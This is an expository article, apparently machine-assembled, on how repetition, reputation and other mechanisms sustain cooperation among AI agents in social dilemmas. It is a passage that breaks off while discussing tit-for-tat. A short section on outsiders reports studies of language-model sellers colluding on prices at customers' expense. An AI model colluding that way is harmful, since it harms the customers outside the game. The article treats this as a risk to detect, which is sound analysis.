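# Repetition, reputation and indirect reciprocity among AI agents, compared by the welfare they recover

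## Social dilemmas and what a cooperation mechanism changes

A social dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting, although all of them would be better off if everyone cooperated than if everyone defected. Two AI agents can face one when they trade services once. For example, one agent cleans datasets and the other translates documents. Each owes the other one job, and both deliver at the same moment. An agent loses 1 point by doing a proper job (in computing time, for instance) and gains 2 points by receiving one. Either agent can instead send back something worthless and lose nothing. The two will not meet again, and nobody else will learn how the trade went.

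Under these conditions, a self-interested agent and its partner both send the worthless file, and a trade that would have left both better off fails. Economists and biologists have studied solutions for decades. One is repetition, where the same two parties meet again and again, so that cheating in one trade spoils the next. Another is a reputation system, which lets strangers look up how a party has treated others before they deal with it. An agent that does one partner a favour may then get one back from another, which is indirect reciprocity. All of these can make cooperation worthwhile for agents that care only about their own score. They may not work equally well, and one way to compare them is by the welfare recovered, which is the share of the lost benefit that each restores.

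### The prisoner's dilemma and its solution

If each agent starts with 1 point, so that no number is negative, the trade becomes the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game of this kind. Cooperating means doing the job, and defecting means skipping it. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent whose choice is shown on the left.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
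| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares cooperation mechanisms on agents built from large language models, uses the same numbers. The game is much older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences to explain the game to an audience of Stanford psychologists.

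A payoff is the number a player gets from an outcome, and by convention it stands for everything the player cares about. If the translating agent also cared about its partner's loss, its true payoffs would differ from those in the table, and there might be no dilemma. Welfare is the sum of the payoffs, as in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026). It is 4 when both agents cooperate, 3 when one does and 2 when neither does. Each act of cooperation therefore raises welfare by one point and lowers the cooperating agent's own payoff by one point.

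An action is strictly dominant if it gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the others do. Defecting is strictly dominant here because it yields 3 instead of 2 against a partner that cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 against a partner that defects. If an agent cooperates with probability *p* and its partner with probability *q*, the agent's expected payoff is 1 − *p* + 2*q*. The agent controls only *p*, and its expected payoff falls as *p* rises, so its best choice is *p* = 0. Tewolde and colleagues include a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash derives this expression and then defects.

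In many games no action is dominant, so game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. The game in the table has exactly one, mutual defection, which is also the outcome with the lowest welfare. An agent that switches from it to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. If both agents cooperate, either can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting, and if only one cooperates, that agent can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting.

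Once players act at several points in time, the Nash equilibrium is too permissive, because it allows unreasonable plans for situations that never arise. Suppose the two agents play the game in the table twice. Each plans to defect in both rounds, except that it would cooperate in the second if both had cooperated in the first. This is a Nash equilibrium, since neither agent can bring about mutual cooperation in the first round by itself. Yet if that round did occur, each agent would do better to abandon its plan and defect in the last round, getting 3 instead of 2. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such plans by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every decision point onward, including points that play never reaches. The two concepts coincide in the one-shot trade, which has only one decision point. They can differ in longer games, where a threat to punish a cheat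 deters nobody if carrying it out would hurt the punisher.

The argument for defecting assumes that the partner's choice is independent of one's own, which may not hold for AI agents. Kundu and colleagues point out that two agents may run on the same model, so an agent that decides to cooperate has some reason to expect its partner to do the same. Decision theories disagree on whether this should count: evidential decision theory takes the correlation into account, while causal decision theory considers only what the choice causes. In their formal model, an agent considering a switch from defection to cooperation assumes that its partner switches too with probability *x*. Cooperating then yields 2*x* on average, against 1 for not switching, so it is better when *x* exceeds one half. When Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar the partner's decision-making was to their own, six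 went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, while GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. The theory of repetition and reputation relies on standard equilibrium concepts, which keep the independence assumption.

### Other dilemmas, and one coordination problem

The donation game generalises this trade by removing the point each player starts with and letting the numbers vary. A donor may pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. If both players can donate, each gets *b* − *c* when both do and 0 when neither does. If only one donates, the donor gets −*c* and the other gets *b*. The prisoner's dilemma above is the case *b* = 2, *c* = 1 with one point added to every payoff. The game suits the study of reputation because the recipient need not be able to return the favour.

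Tewolde and colleagues add three games in which defection takes other forms. In the public goods game, each of three players has one unit and may put it into a common pool. The pool grows by half and all three share it equally, whether they contributed or not, so a contributor gets back only half a unit from their own contribution. Each player ends with 1.5 units if all contribute and 1 if none do. If one player free-rides, that player ends with 2 and the two contributors with 1 each. A lone contributor ends with 0.5 and the others with 1.5 each.

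The traveler's dilemma describes a price war. Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Both could earn 5, but naming 4 against a rival's 5 earns 6 and leaves the rival with 2. Naming 5 is never better than naming 4, and once both sellers rule out 5, the same reasoning rules out 4 and then 3, so both name 2 and earn 2.

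In the trust game, the players have different roles. An investor has already put $1 into a business and decides whether to put in another $4. The business multiplies its money by four, and its owner decides, without seeing the investor's choice, whether to share the proceeds equally. If the investor puts in the $4, each player gets $10 when the owner shares, but the investor gets $0 and the owner $20 when the owner keeps everything. If the investor holds back, the investor gets $6 and the owner $2 when the owner shares, and each gets $4 when the owner doesn't. Keeping the money is strictly dominant for the owner. The investor has no dominant action, because investing is better if the owner shares, so it holds back only after working out that the owner won't share.

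| Game | Everyone cooperates | Everyone defects | One player defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 each | 1 each | defector 3, partner 0 |
| Donation game, both donating | *b* − *c* each | 0 each | defector *b*, partner −*c* |
| Public goods, three players | 1.5 each | 1 each | defector 2, others 1 each |
| Traveler's dilemma | 5 each | 2 each | by naming 4: defector 6, rival 2 |
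| Trust game | 10 each | 4 each | owner 20, investor 0; or investor 6, owner 2 |

In each of these games, the mutual defection in the third column is the only Nash equilibrium. The stag hunt looks similar but has three equilibria. Two hunters choose separately between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. In the version that Kundu and colleagues use, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0, and a joint stag is worth more than a hare to both. A hunter who expects the other to go for the stag does best to do the same, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Both hunting hares is another, and in the third both choose at random. Neither hunter gains by letting the other down, so the obstacle is a lack of confidence in each other, which makes this a coordination problem. Tewolde and colleagues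 ran it only as a check on their set-up, apart from the four dilemmas in their main results.

### What counts as a cooperation mechanism

A cooperation mechanism changes the interaction so that cooperating can become an agent's best choice. Tewolde and colleagues require that players remain free to act as they would in the original game and that the change add no new payoffs to the system.

The first condition excludes force. If a platform inspected every file and blocked the worthless ones, its agents would have no way to defect, so there would be no dilemma. The second excludes subsidies. If the platform paid 1.5 points for every proper job, cooperating would be strictly dominant, yielding 3.5 against 3 when the other player cooperates and 1.5 against 1 when the other defects. But the platform would spend 3 points per trade to raise welfare by 2. The second condition does allow payments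 between players, since they add up to zero.

Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* lists what a designer can still change, including whom an agent meets, what information it sees, and which agreements or forms of delegation are open to it. Repetition and reputation change the first two. Mediation (letting a third party choose one's move according to a public, conditional plan) and contracting (agreeing on payments that depend on what each player does) change the last. In mechanism design, a "mechanism" usually means a game that a designer writes from scratch, whereas a cooperation mechanism is always added to an existing game.

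Many useless changes would satisfy both conditions, so a mechanism also needs a test of success. Tewolde and colleagues' gold standard is that the players can reach, in equilibrium, an outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. For most of their mechanisms, they prove this with a subgame perfect equilibrium. For the trading agents, meeting the standard means 2 points each instead of 1. It makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because universal defection remains an equilibrium.

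Cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that bind nobody, fails the test. Two agents may promise each other proper work before they trade, but a promise doesn't change any of the four payoffs. Skipping the job still yields 3 instead of 2 if the partner keeps its word, and 1 instead of 0 if it does not. An agent that means to cheat would make the same promise, so its partner learns nothing from it. A third party that recommends an action to each agent does no better, because an agent advised to cooperate still gains by ignoring the advice. Talk has a better chance in the stag hunt, where a hunter who believes the other's announcement wants to join in.

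Moving first also fails to produce cooperation, even though it does bind the first mover. If the data-cleaning agent delivers a proper job and its partner sees this before choosing, the partner gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. It therefore defects, which leaves the first mover with 0. If the first mover defects, the partner defects too, and each gets 1. The first mover foresees both replies, so it defects. The commitment fails because an agent that has already delivered cannot make its delivery conditional on what it gets in return.

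Tewolde and colleagues extend this conclusion to all their dilemmas, arguing that defecting stays dominant. In the trust game, however, the order of moves helps if the player for whom defecting is dominant commits in advance not to defect. If the business owner could commit to sharing, and the investor saw this before deciding, the investor would invest to get 10 instead of 6, and the owner would get 10 instead of 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is dominant for both players, so binding one leaves the other free to defect.

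### Changing the interaction or changing the agent

The alternative is to change the agents themselves. A developer can instruct a model to adopt a prosocial persona, or fine-tune it towards moral decisions. An agent that gives substantial weight to its partner's payoff may no longer face a dilemma. Tewolde grants that such methods can help where providers and users choose to apply them.

On an open platform, somebody else makes that choice. Tewolde describes agents from different providers, serving users with different goals, that buy services from one another and divide up work. The platform's owner decides whether two agents meet once or many times and whether either can look up the other's past, but does not write their prompts. Users have a reason to leave out the moral instruction, because a user whose agent defects collects 3 points instead of 2 from every partner that cooperates and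 1 instead of 0 from every partner that defects. The people who configure the agents therefore face a prisoner's dilemma themselves.

The owner also cannot count on the dispositions that models bring with them. In the one-shot games that Tewolde and colleagues ran, recent models instructed to maximise their own points consistently defected. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, matched their prompts to experiments with people and told the model that its opponent would change across rounds. Several open-source models cooperated more than 80% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for people. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models from seven providers, with cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma of 69 to 72% among Anthropic's models and 8 to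 57% among Google's. These games differ from the one-shot trade in their prompts and number of rounds, so the results do not contradict one another. But a platform that admits agents from any provider has to expect the whole range, and a rule that works only among cooperative agents would let the rest exploit them.

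## Welfare recovered: what the measure counts and what it leaves out

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 2 points if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone defects, so a mechanism can win back at most one point per agent by moving them from defection to cooperation. Welfare recovered is the fraction of that point which the agents actually obtain:

welfare recovered = (W − W_defect) / (W_cooperate − W_defect)

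Welfare recovered is (W − W_defect) / (W_cooperate − W_defect), where W is the average payoff per agent under the mechanism, W_defect is the payoff when everyone defects, and W_cooperate is the payoff when everyone cooperates. When Tewolde and colleagues had six language models play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, the models averaged 1.77 points a round, so the welfare recovered was (1.77 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 0.77.

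Dividing by the gap between the two extremes puts different games on one scale. Half a point is the whole possible gain in the public goods game, where payoffs rise from 1 to 1.5, but only a twelfth of the possible gain in the trust game, where they rise from 4 to 10.

A score of 0.77 does not mean that the mechanism produced all of it, because some agents cooperate anyway. A second reading therefore counts only the gain over the same agents without a mechanism:

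gain over baseline = (score with mechanism − score without) / (1 − score without)

Across the four dilemmas, repetition scored 0.587 and the unmodified games 0.072. Repetition therefore closed (0.587 − 0.072) / (1 − 0.072), or about 0.55, of the gap between the unmodified games and a full score of 1. This is close to its raw score because these models hardly cooperate on their own. If a more cooperative group reached 0.6 unaided, a mechanism that raised it to 0.7 would close only a quarter of the remaining gap.

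When mechanisms share a baseline, ranking them by final score or by gain over the baseline gives the same order. The two rankings can differ when studies use different agents, whose baselines may not match. For example, a mechanism that raises one population from 0.6 to 0.7 has a higher final score but a smaller gain than one that raises another population from 0 to 0.5.

### Welfare and the cooperation rate

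The cooperation rate is the share of choices that are cooperative. In the donation game it equals welfare recovered, because every donation adds *b* − *c* to the total, whatever the partner does. Agents that donate 60% of the time recover 60% of the possible welfare. The same holds for the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1, where each cooperative choice adds one point to the total, and for the public goods game, where each contribution adds half a unit.

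In the traveler's dilemma, the share of welfare recovered can differ from the share of cooperative choices. The seller who names the lower price gains the 2 points that the other loses, so the two payoffs always add up to twice the lower price. If both sellers name 4, they recover (4 − 2) / (5 − 2) = 0.67 of the welfare, although neither chose the fully cooperative price of 5. If one names 5 and the other 2, they earn 0 and 4, an average of 2, so they recover nothing even though half of the choices were cooperative.

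In the trust game, the investor's $4 raises the total from $8 to $20 whether or not the owner shares the proceeds. Welfare recovered is therefore 1 even if the owner keeps everything, the same as if the two had split the $20 equally. A high score in this game is evidence that investors invested, but not that owners shared.

In some prisoner's dilemmas, agents can earn more by mixing cooperation and defection than by always cooperating. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, defecting is still strictly dominant, and both agents still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But two agents that take turns exploiting each other now alternate between payoffs of 5 and 0, so each averages 2.5 a round, compared with 2 for steady cooperation. They cooperate half of the time and recover (2.5 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 1.5. The measure has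 a maximum of 1 in such a game only if W_cooperate is replaced with the highest welfare that any combination of actions can reach.

### What goes into the average

A single score for a mechanism averages over rounds, partners and games. Each average needs weights, and the choice of weights can change which of two mechanisms scores higher. The table gives a separate invented example for each average.

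| Average over | Weights | Mechanism A | Mechanism B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Ten rounds, all equal | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Rounds | Each round worth 0.8 of the one before | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Partners | Only copies of the same model | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Partners | All pairings of two models | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Games | Prisoner's dilemma and public goods equal | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Games | Three quarters on public goods | 0.45 | 0.53 |

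In the example for rounds, agents under mechanism A cooperate for three rounds and then defect for seven, while agents under mechanism B defect for three rounds and then cooperate for seven. If all rounds count equally, B recovers more welfare. But if each round is followed by another only with probability δ (the continuation probability), later rounds may never take place, so it makes sense to give them less weight. With δ at 0.8, A recovers more welfare under this weighting.

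Tewolde and colleagues use this weighting. They always play 15 rounds to avoid noise from games ending early or late, and they report that stopping there introduces an error of at most 4.2% of the game's payoff range. They advise against the plain average used in some other studies because the prompt describes a game that may end after any round, and a plain average would score the agents on a different game.

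The welfare a mechanism recovers can depend on whether models meet only copies of themselves (self-play) or different models (cross-play). Suppose two copies of a model recover 0.9 under mechanism A and 0.7 under mechanism B, while a mixed pair recovers 0.3 under A and 0.6 under B. A does better in self-play, but B does better on average across all ordered pairings of two models, half of which are mixed. Tewolde and colleagues run every pairing of their six models in their two-player games. Only 6 of the 36 ordered pairs are self-play, so their scores mostly reflect cross-play.

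The averages also give the four games equal weight. Repetition's 0.587 is the mean of 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.33 in the public goods game, 0.36 in the traveler's dilemma and 0.89 in the trust game. Equal weights suit a platform where these four situations matter equally, but few platforms will be like that. In the table, mechanism A recovers 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.3 in the public goods game, while mechanism B recovers 0.6 and 0.5. B is the better choice for a platform that mostly hosts group projects, which resemble the public goods game, even though A has the higher unweighted average.

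### Three ways to score a population

How much an agent earns depends on whom it meets, so a score for a mixed population also depends on how common each type of agent is. An example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.8 and two types of agent. Grim trigger cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for good, while the other type always defects. Two grim-trigger agents earn 2 a round each, and two defectors earn 1 each. When the two types meet, the defector gets 3 and grim trigger gets 0 in the first round, and both get 1 in every later round. The first round carries a fifth of the total weight, so the defector averages 1.4 a round and grim trigger averages 0.8.

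| Average payoff to | Against grim trigger | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 2 | 0.8 |
| **Defector** | 1.4 | 1 |

**The uniform mean** treats all agents as equally common. Grim trigger earns (2 + 0.8) / 2 = 1.4 and the defector earns (1.4 + 1) / 2 = 1.2. The population averages 1.3, so welfare recovered is 0.30. This figure measures how well the mechanism works among the agents on the tester's list, including any that are easy to exploit. It also depends on which agents are listed. If the tester adds three more copies of the defector, grim trigger drops to 1.04 and the defector to 1.08, so the defector now earns more than grim trigger although neither has changed its behaviour.

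**Replicator dynamics** describe a population in which agents that earn more become more common, for instance because users switch to them. Tewolde and colleagues use a version with exponential weights. In the standard form of that rule, an agent *i* with current share *x*ᵢ and average payoff *f*ᵢ against the current population gets a new share of

*x*ᵢ · exp(η*f*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *x*ⱼ · exp(η*f*ⱼ)

The sum runs over all agents, and η, which is 0.1 in their experiments, sets the speed of change. If the two agents start with half of the population each, grim trigger's payoff is 1.4 and the defector's is 1.2. Grim trigger's new share is exp(0.14) / (exp(0.14) + exp(0.12)) = 1.150 / (1.150 + 1.127), or 50.5%. As grim trigger spreads, it meets more partners that cooperate with it, and its lead grows. The defectors eventually almost disappear, and welfare recovered approaches 1, compared with 0.30 under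 the uniform mean.

In the one-shot game, the same rule reduces cooperation. When the population is evenly split, agents that always cooperate earn 1 and defectors earn 2, so the cooperators' share falls from 50% to 47.5% in one step and keeps falling towards zero.

Tewolde and colleagues run 1,000 such steps and then score each model against the remaining population, which raises welfare recovered under repetition from 0.587 to 0.992. These scores describe welfare after users have moved to the agents with the highest payoffs, but they may not hold from other starting populations. In the example, grim trigger earns more than the defector only while it makes up over a quarter of the population. If it starts at 20%, the defectors take over and welfare recovered falls to 0. The rule also only shifts shares among agents already present, so it does not cover a developer who builds a new agent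 to exploit the survivors.

**Deviation ratings** rank the agents themselves. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, designed them for games with any number of players whose interests may partly agree. Imagine that each user picks an agent, and that an adviser recommends a pick to every user, drawing the recommendations together from a distribution that all users know. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no user would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the advice and always pick one particular agent. An agent's rating is the average change in payoff for a user who insists on that agent:

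rating of *a* = Σ σ(*s*) · [payoff from picking *a* while the others follow *s* − payoff from following *s*]

Here *s* is a combination of recommendations and σ(*s*) is its probability. Ratings are at most 0, and an agent with a rating closer to 0 is a better pick.

Many distributions can be equilibria, so Marris and colleagues select the strictest. They look for the distribution that makes even the most attractive deviation as unattractive as possible, fix the ratings of the agents that set this limit, and repeat for the rest. Each step is a linear program that standard software can solve efficiently. The ratings always exist and are unique. Nash equilibria would work less well because they are hard to compute, and a game can have several disconnected ones with no agreed way to choose among them.

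For the two agents in the table, the strictest distribution recommends grim trigger to both users a quarter of the time and the defector to both the rest of the time. A user who insists on grim trigger gets 0.8 instead of 1 in three quarters of the cases. A user who insists on the defector gets 1.4 instead of 2 in a quarter of the cases. Either choice loses 0.15 on average, so both agents have a rating of −0.15. The tie makes sense because each agent is the best pick when the other user picks it too.

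Adding copies of an agent leaves deviation ratings unchanged, a property called clone invariance. Marris and colleagues illustrate it with a variant of rock-paper-scissors. The uniform mean ranks rock first, but it ranks scissors first when most strategies in the population are close to paper. Deviation ratings rate the strategies equally in both cases. Marris and colleagues also applied the method to LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 language-model tasks, and found four models tied for first, each with its own strengths. Clone invariance is useful when two entries are versions of one model, as with the two Gemini variants in CoopEval.

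The ratings show which agent a user should pick under a given mechanism, but they cannot be used to compare mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues convert them into ranks from 1 to 6, so the average rank of the six models is 3.5 under every mechanism. A good rating also does not imply high welfare. In the example, the distribution behind the ratings gives each user only 1.25 points, a quarter of the possible gain.

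Replicator dynamics and deviation ratings both need a payoff for every fixed pairing of agents. Under a reputation mechanism, partners change from round to round, so Tewolde and colleagues found no sensible way to construct such payoffs and report only the uniform mean. Any comparison of repetition with reputation in their data must therefore use only the uniform mean.

### Price of anarchy and price of stability

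Computer scientists have two older measures of how much welfare a group loses to self-interest. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, define the price of anarchy as the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium, and the price of stability as the same ratio for the best equilibrium. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium, so both ratios are 4 / 2 = 2. In the three-player public goods game both are 4.5 / 3 = 1.5. In the stag hunt the price of stability is 1, because hunting the stag together is an equilibrium.

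A successful cooperation mechanism lowers the price of stability. When two agents repeat the prisoner's dilemma with a high enough δ, steady cooperation becomes an equilibrium and the price of stability falls from 2 to 1. The price of anarchy stays at 2 because universal defection is still an equilibrium. The two prices mark the range of what rational agents might do, and welfare recovered shows where actual agents fall within that range, from 0 at the worst equilibrium to 1 at the best. Unlike the two prices, welfare recovered also applies to agents that are not in equilibrium, which is to be expected of a mixed group of language models.

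Both prices also change when the same constant is added to every payoff, as Apt and Schäfer point out. Without the point that each agent starts with, the prisoner's dilemma has an equilibrium welfare of 0, and the ratio is undefined. If each agent starts with ten points, the ratio is 22 / 20 = 1.1, and the dilemma looks almost harmless. Welfare recovered is the same in all these versions because the constant cancels out in both differences.

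Welfare recovered does not measure how strong the temptation to defect is. Apt and Schäfer propose a separate measure for that, the selfishness level. It is the smallest fraction α of the group's total welfare that, when added to each player's own payoff, makes a welfare-maximising outcome an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting on a cooperator gains the defector 1 point and lowers the group's total by 1, so the level is 1. The public goods game has the same level. In the traveler's dilemma, undercutting a price of 5 by naming 4 gains the player 1 point and lowers the group's total by 2, so the level is 0.5. Two mechanisms with equal scores may therefore have been tested on problems of unequal difficulty.

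### Payments, shares, outsiders and costs

An individual agent can score above 1. If two agents agree that one will give the other half a point for cooperating, and both then cooperate, they end with 2.5 and 1.5 points, or individual scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The average is still 1, because the transfer creates no points. With contracts, two of the six models in CoopEval scored above 1 while the population averaged 0.801. An agent can also score above 1 without a contract by exploiting its partner. A lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma gets 3 points, a score of 2, and its partner gets 0, a score of −1. Because an individual score measures only how well that agent did, the welfare a mechanism recovers has to be measured by the population's average.

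The average does not show how gains are divided. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) applies a formula of the same form to the profits of competing sellers and gives three example pairs of scores: 0.1 and 0.1, 0 and 0.2, and −0.1 and 0.3. All three pairs have the same average, although one seller in the last pair is worse off than under ordinary competition. A measure that drops to zero whenever one seller gains nothing would catch this case, but according to the paper, it would also classify a market as fully competitive while another seller makes large extra profits. Reporting the lowest individual score next to the average avoids both problems.

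The formula leaves out people outside the game. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers that keep their prices at 5 recover all the welfare the formula counts, while their customers pay 5 instead of 2. If the extra profit comes entirely from the customers, total welfare including theirs has not risen. Economists use the same calculation to detect harm. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) sets 0 as the profit under competition and 1 as the profit under monopoly, so a higher score means more collusion. Tewolde therefore wants evaluations to examine who benefits from cooperation and who is harmed by it.

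Outsiders can also be harmed when the score is low. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports on simulated markets run by language models. In 4 of 20 markets with Gemini sellers, the price froze at 3.00 and each seller earned less than half of its competitive profit. The sellers' own score in those markets would be negative, even though their customers paid far more than a monopolist or successful cartel would have charged.

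Finally, running a mechanism takes resources. When these come out of the players' payoffs, welfare recovered includes the loss, but the cooperation rate does not. Punishment is the standard example because it lowers the payoffs of both the target and the punisher. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, an experiment with human groups, the option to punish raised contributions. Yet in the early rounds these groups earned less than groups that could only express disapproval. They also earned less than groups with no sanctions, though that difference was not quite statistically significant. Their earnings then rose over time, so the comparison depends on how long the interaction lasts. In the simulations of *How costly punishment, diversity, and density of connectivity influence cooperation*, adding punishment alone reduced defection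 but significantly lowered the average payoff.

The resources a mechanism uses outside the game need a separate entry, because CoopEval's payoffs don't deduct anything for storing records or for the computing time agents spend reading histories or negotiating contracts. Suppose one mechanism recovers 0.80 in the prisoner's dilemma and uses resources worth 0.25 points per agent each round, while another recovers 0.60 and uses 0.02. After these deductions they recover 0.55 and 0.58, so the second is ahead. In the public goods game, where only half a point per player is at stake, a deduction of 0.25 points would remove half of the possible gain.

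## Repetition and direct reciprocity

A platform could have the data-cleaning agent and the translating agent trade repeatedly by routing their next trades to each other and keeping a log that both can read. The platform doesn't have to enforce anything, because an agent that sends a worthless file today may not get good work from its partner tomorrow.

### Meeting again and reciprocating

An agent in a repeated game practices direct reciprocity when it treats its partner according to how the partner treated it. A game can repeat for hundreds of rounds without any reciprocity. Two agents that always defect, for example, are in equilibrium however often they meet. Two agents that cooperate in every round whatever happens don't reciprocate either. They recover all the welfare, but each could start defecting without losing anything.

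Some language models behave much like the first pair. In the ten-round games of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 1.0% after its opponent had defected. Claude Opus 4.6 reciprocated, with rates of 92.8% and 4.5%.

Reciprocity also needs an uncertain ending. If both agents know that round ten is the last, neither can be punished later for defecting in it, so both defect. Their choices in round nine then can't affect round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, holds for any known number of rounds. Theorists avoid it by assuming that the game continues after each round with probability δ, so no round is certain to be the last. The game then lasts 1 / (1 − δ) rounds on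 average, or five when δ is 0.8.

Few players follow backward induction all the way to the first round. People still cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in a known last round. In the same ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 56.9% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten. These frontier models had only one trial per condition. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, also announced that the tenth round would be the last. Four of their models cooperated in every round, and GPT-5 defected only in the last. The known ending therefore reduced welfare only slightly in their experiment, but only because GPT-5 did not extend its reasoning about the last round to round nine.

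### How likely the next round has to be

Grim trigger, which answers any defection by defecting for good, gives the simplest condition for cooperation. Let R be an agent's payoff per round when everyone cooperates, T its payoff when it alone defects, and P its payoff when everyone defects. Against a partner that plays grim trigger, an agent that always cooperates expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

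An agent that defects now gets T once. Its partner then defects in every later round, and the agent's best reply is to defect too, so it expects

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

In the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 points and defecting is worth 3 + 4 = 7. The threat is also credible, because once both agents defect, neither gains by cooperating alone. Grim trigger is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium whenever the condition holds.

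The table applies the condition to the payoffs Tewolde and colleagues use. Its last column shows how many rounds of mutual defection would deter cheating at δ = 0.8 if the players then went back to cooperating.

| Game | R | T | P | Smallest δ | Rounds of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Public goods, three players | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
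| Traveler's dilemma | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Trust game (owner) | 10 | 20 | 4 | 0.625 | 3 |
| Donation game | *b* − *c* | *b* | 0 | *c*/*b* | 2 if *b* = 2, *c* = 1 |

In the traveler's dilemma, a seller gains 1 by undercutting and loses 3 in every later round, so a one-in-four chance of another round is enough to deter undercutting. The trust game needs the highest δ because the owner doubles its payoff by keeping everything. The investor gains nothing by holding back from an owner who shares, since doing so earns 6 instead of 10.

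In the donation game, cooperation is worthwhile when δ, the probability of another round, is above *c*/*b*, the ratio of the donor's cost to the recipient's benefit. If the cost is half the benefit, δ must be above 0.5. If the cost is nine tenths of the benefit, δ must be above 0.9, which means the game must last more than ten rounds on average.

Tewolde and colleagues set δ to 0.8, above the thresholds for all four of their games, and show each agent only the last three rounds. Agents can still follow a version of grim trigger by cooperating only if nobody defected in the visible rounds. After one defection, both agents keep defecting, because the visible rounds always include a more recent defection when the first drops out of view. The δ thresholds in these four games therefore stay the same, and even one visible round would be enough. For games in general, Tewolde and colleagues claim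 only a Nash equilibrium under limited histories, provided that the history is long enough.

A short memory changes what happens after the first defection. With a complete log, grim trigger never returns to cooperation. If the log shows only the last three rounds, three rounds of mutual cooperation would clear it of defections, although neither agent can bring those rounds about alone. With this short log, if an agent defects once and its partner does not retaliate, nobody can see the defection four rounds later.

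Deterrence also doesn't require permanent punishment. An agent that cheats gains T − R at once, then loses (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) over *n* rounds of mutual defection. At δ = 0.8, three rounds are enough to deter cheating in all four games. When some defections are accidents, a shorter punishment loses less welfare.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked game theorists to submit computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played every other for 200 rounds, and tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won with the most points overall. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod published the results and invited entries for a second tournament, which tit-for-tat also won.

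In his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod concluded that a player should not defect first, should answer a defection with a defection, and should cooperate again once the opponent does. He also advised against trying to outscore the opponent. Tit-for-tat cannot finish a match ahead of its opponent, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won on total points because many of its opponents ended up cooperating with it.

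Later critics pointed out how much the ranking depended on the other entries. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. It did much worse in the second, where more programs exploited its tolerance of single defections. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) tested language models against 240 classical strategies and found that the models did as well as the best of these strategies, and sometimes better. This result may also depend on which strategies were entered.

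Tit-for-tat also relies on a threat that a self-interested agent would not want to carry out. Suppose two agents use it in the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.8, and one has just defected. If the other retaliates, the two take turns defecting, and the retaliator gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, worth 8.3 points. If it cooperates instead, both go back to cooperating, which is worth 10. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat is a subgame perfect equilibrium only when δ is exactly 0.5.

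### What one mistake costs

An agent can also defect by accident, for instance because a file is corrupted in transit. Suppose two agents with the same strategy have been cooperating, one defects by mistake, and no further mistakes follow. Their loss depends on how they respond.

Under **tit-for-tat**, the partner copies the defection in the next round, while the first agent copies the partner's earlier cooperation. They keep swapping roles this way, so one agent defects in every round and the pair earns 3 points a round instead of 4.

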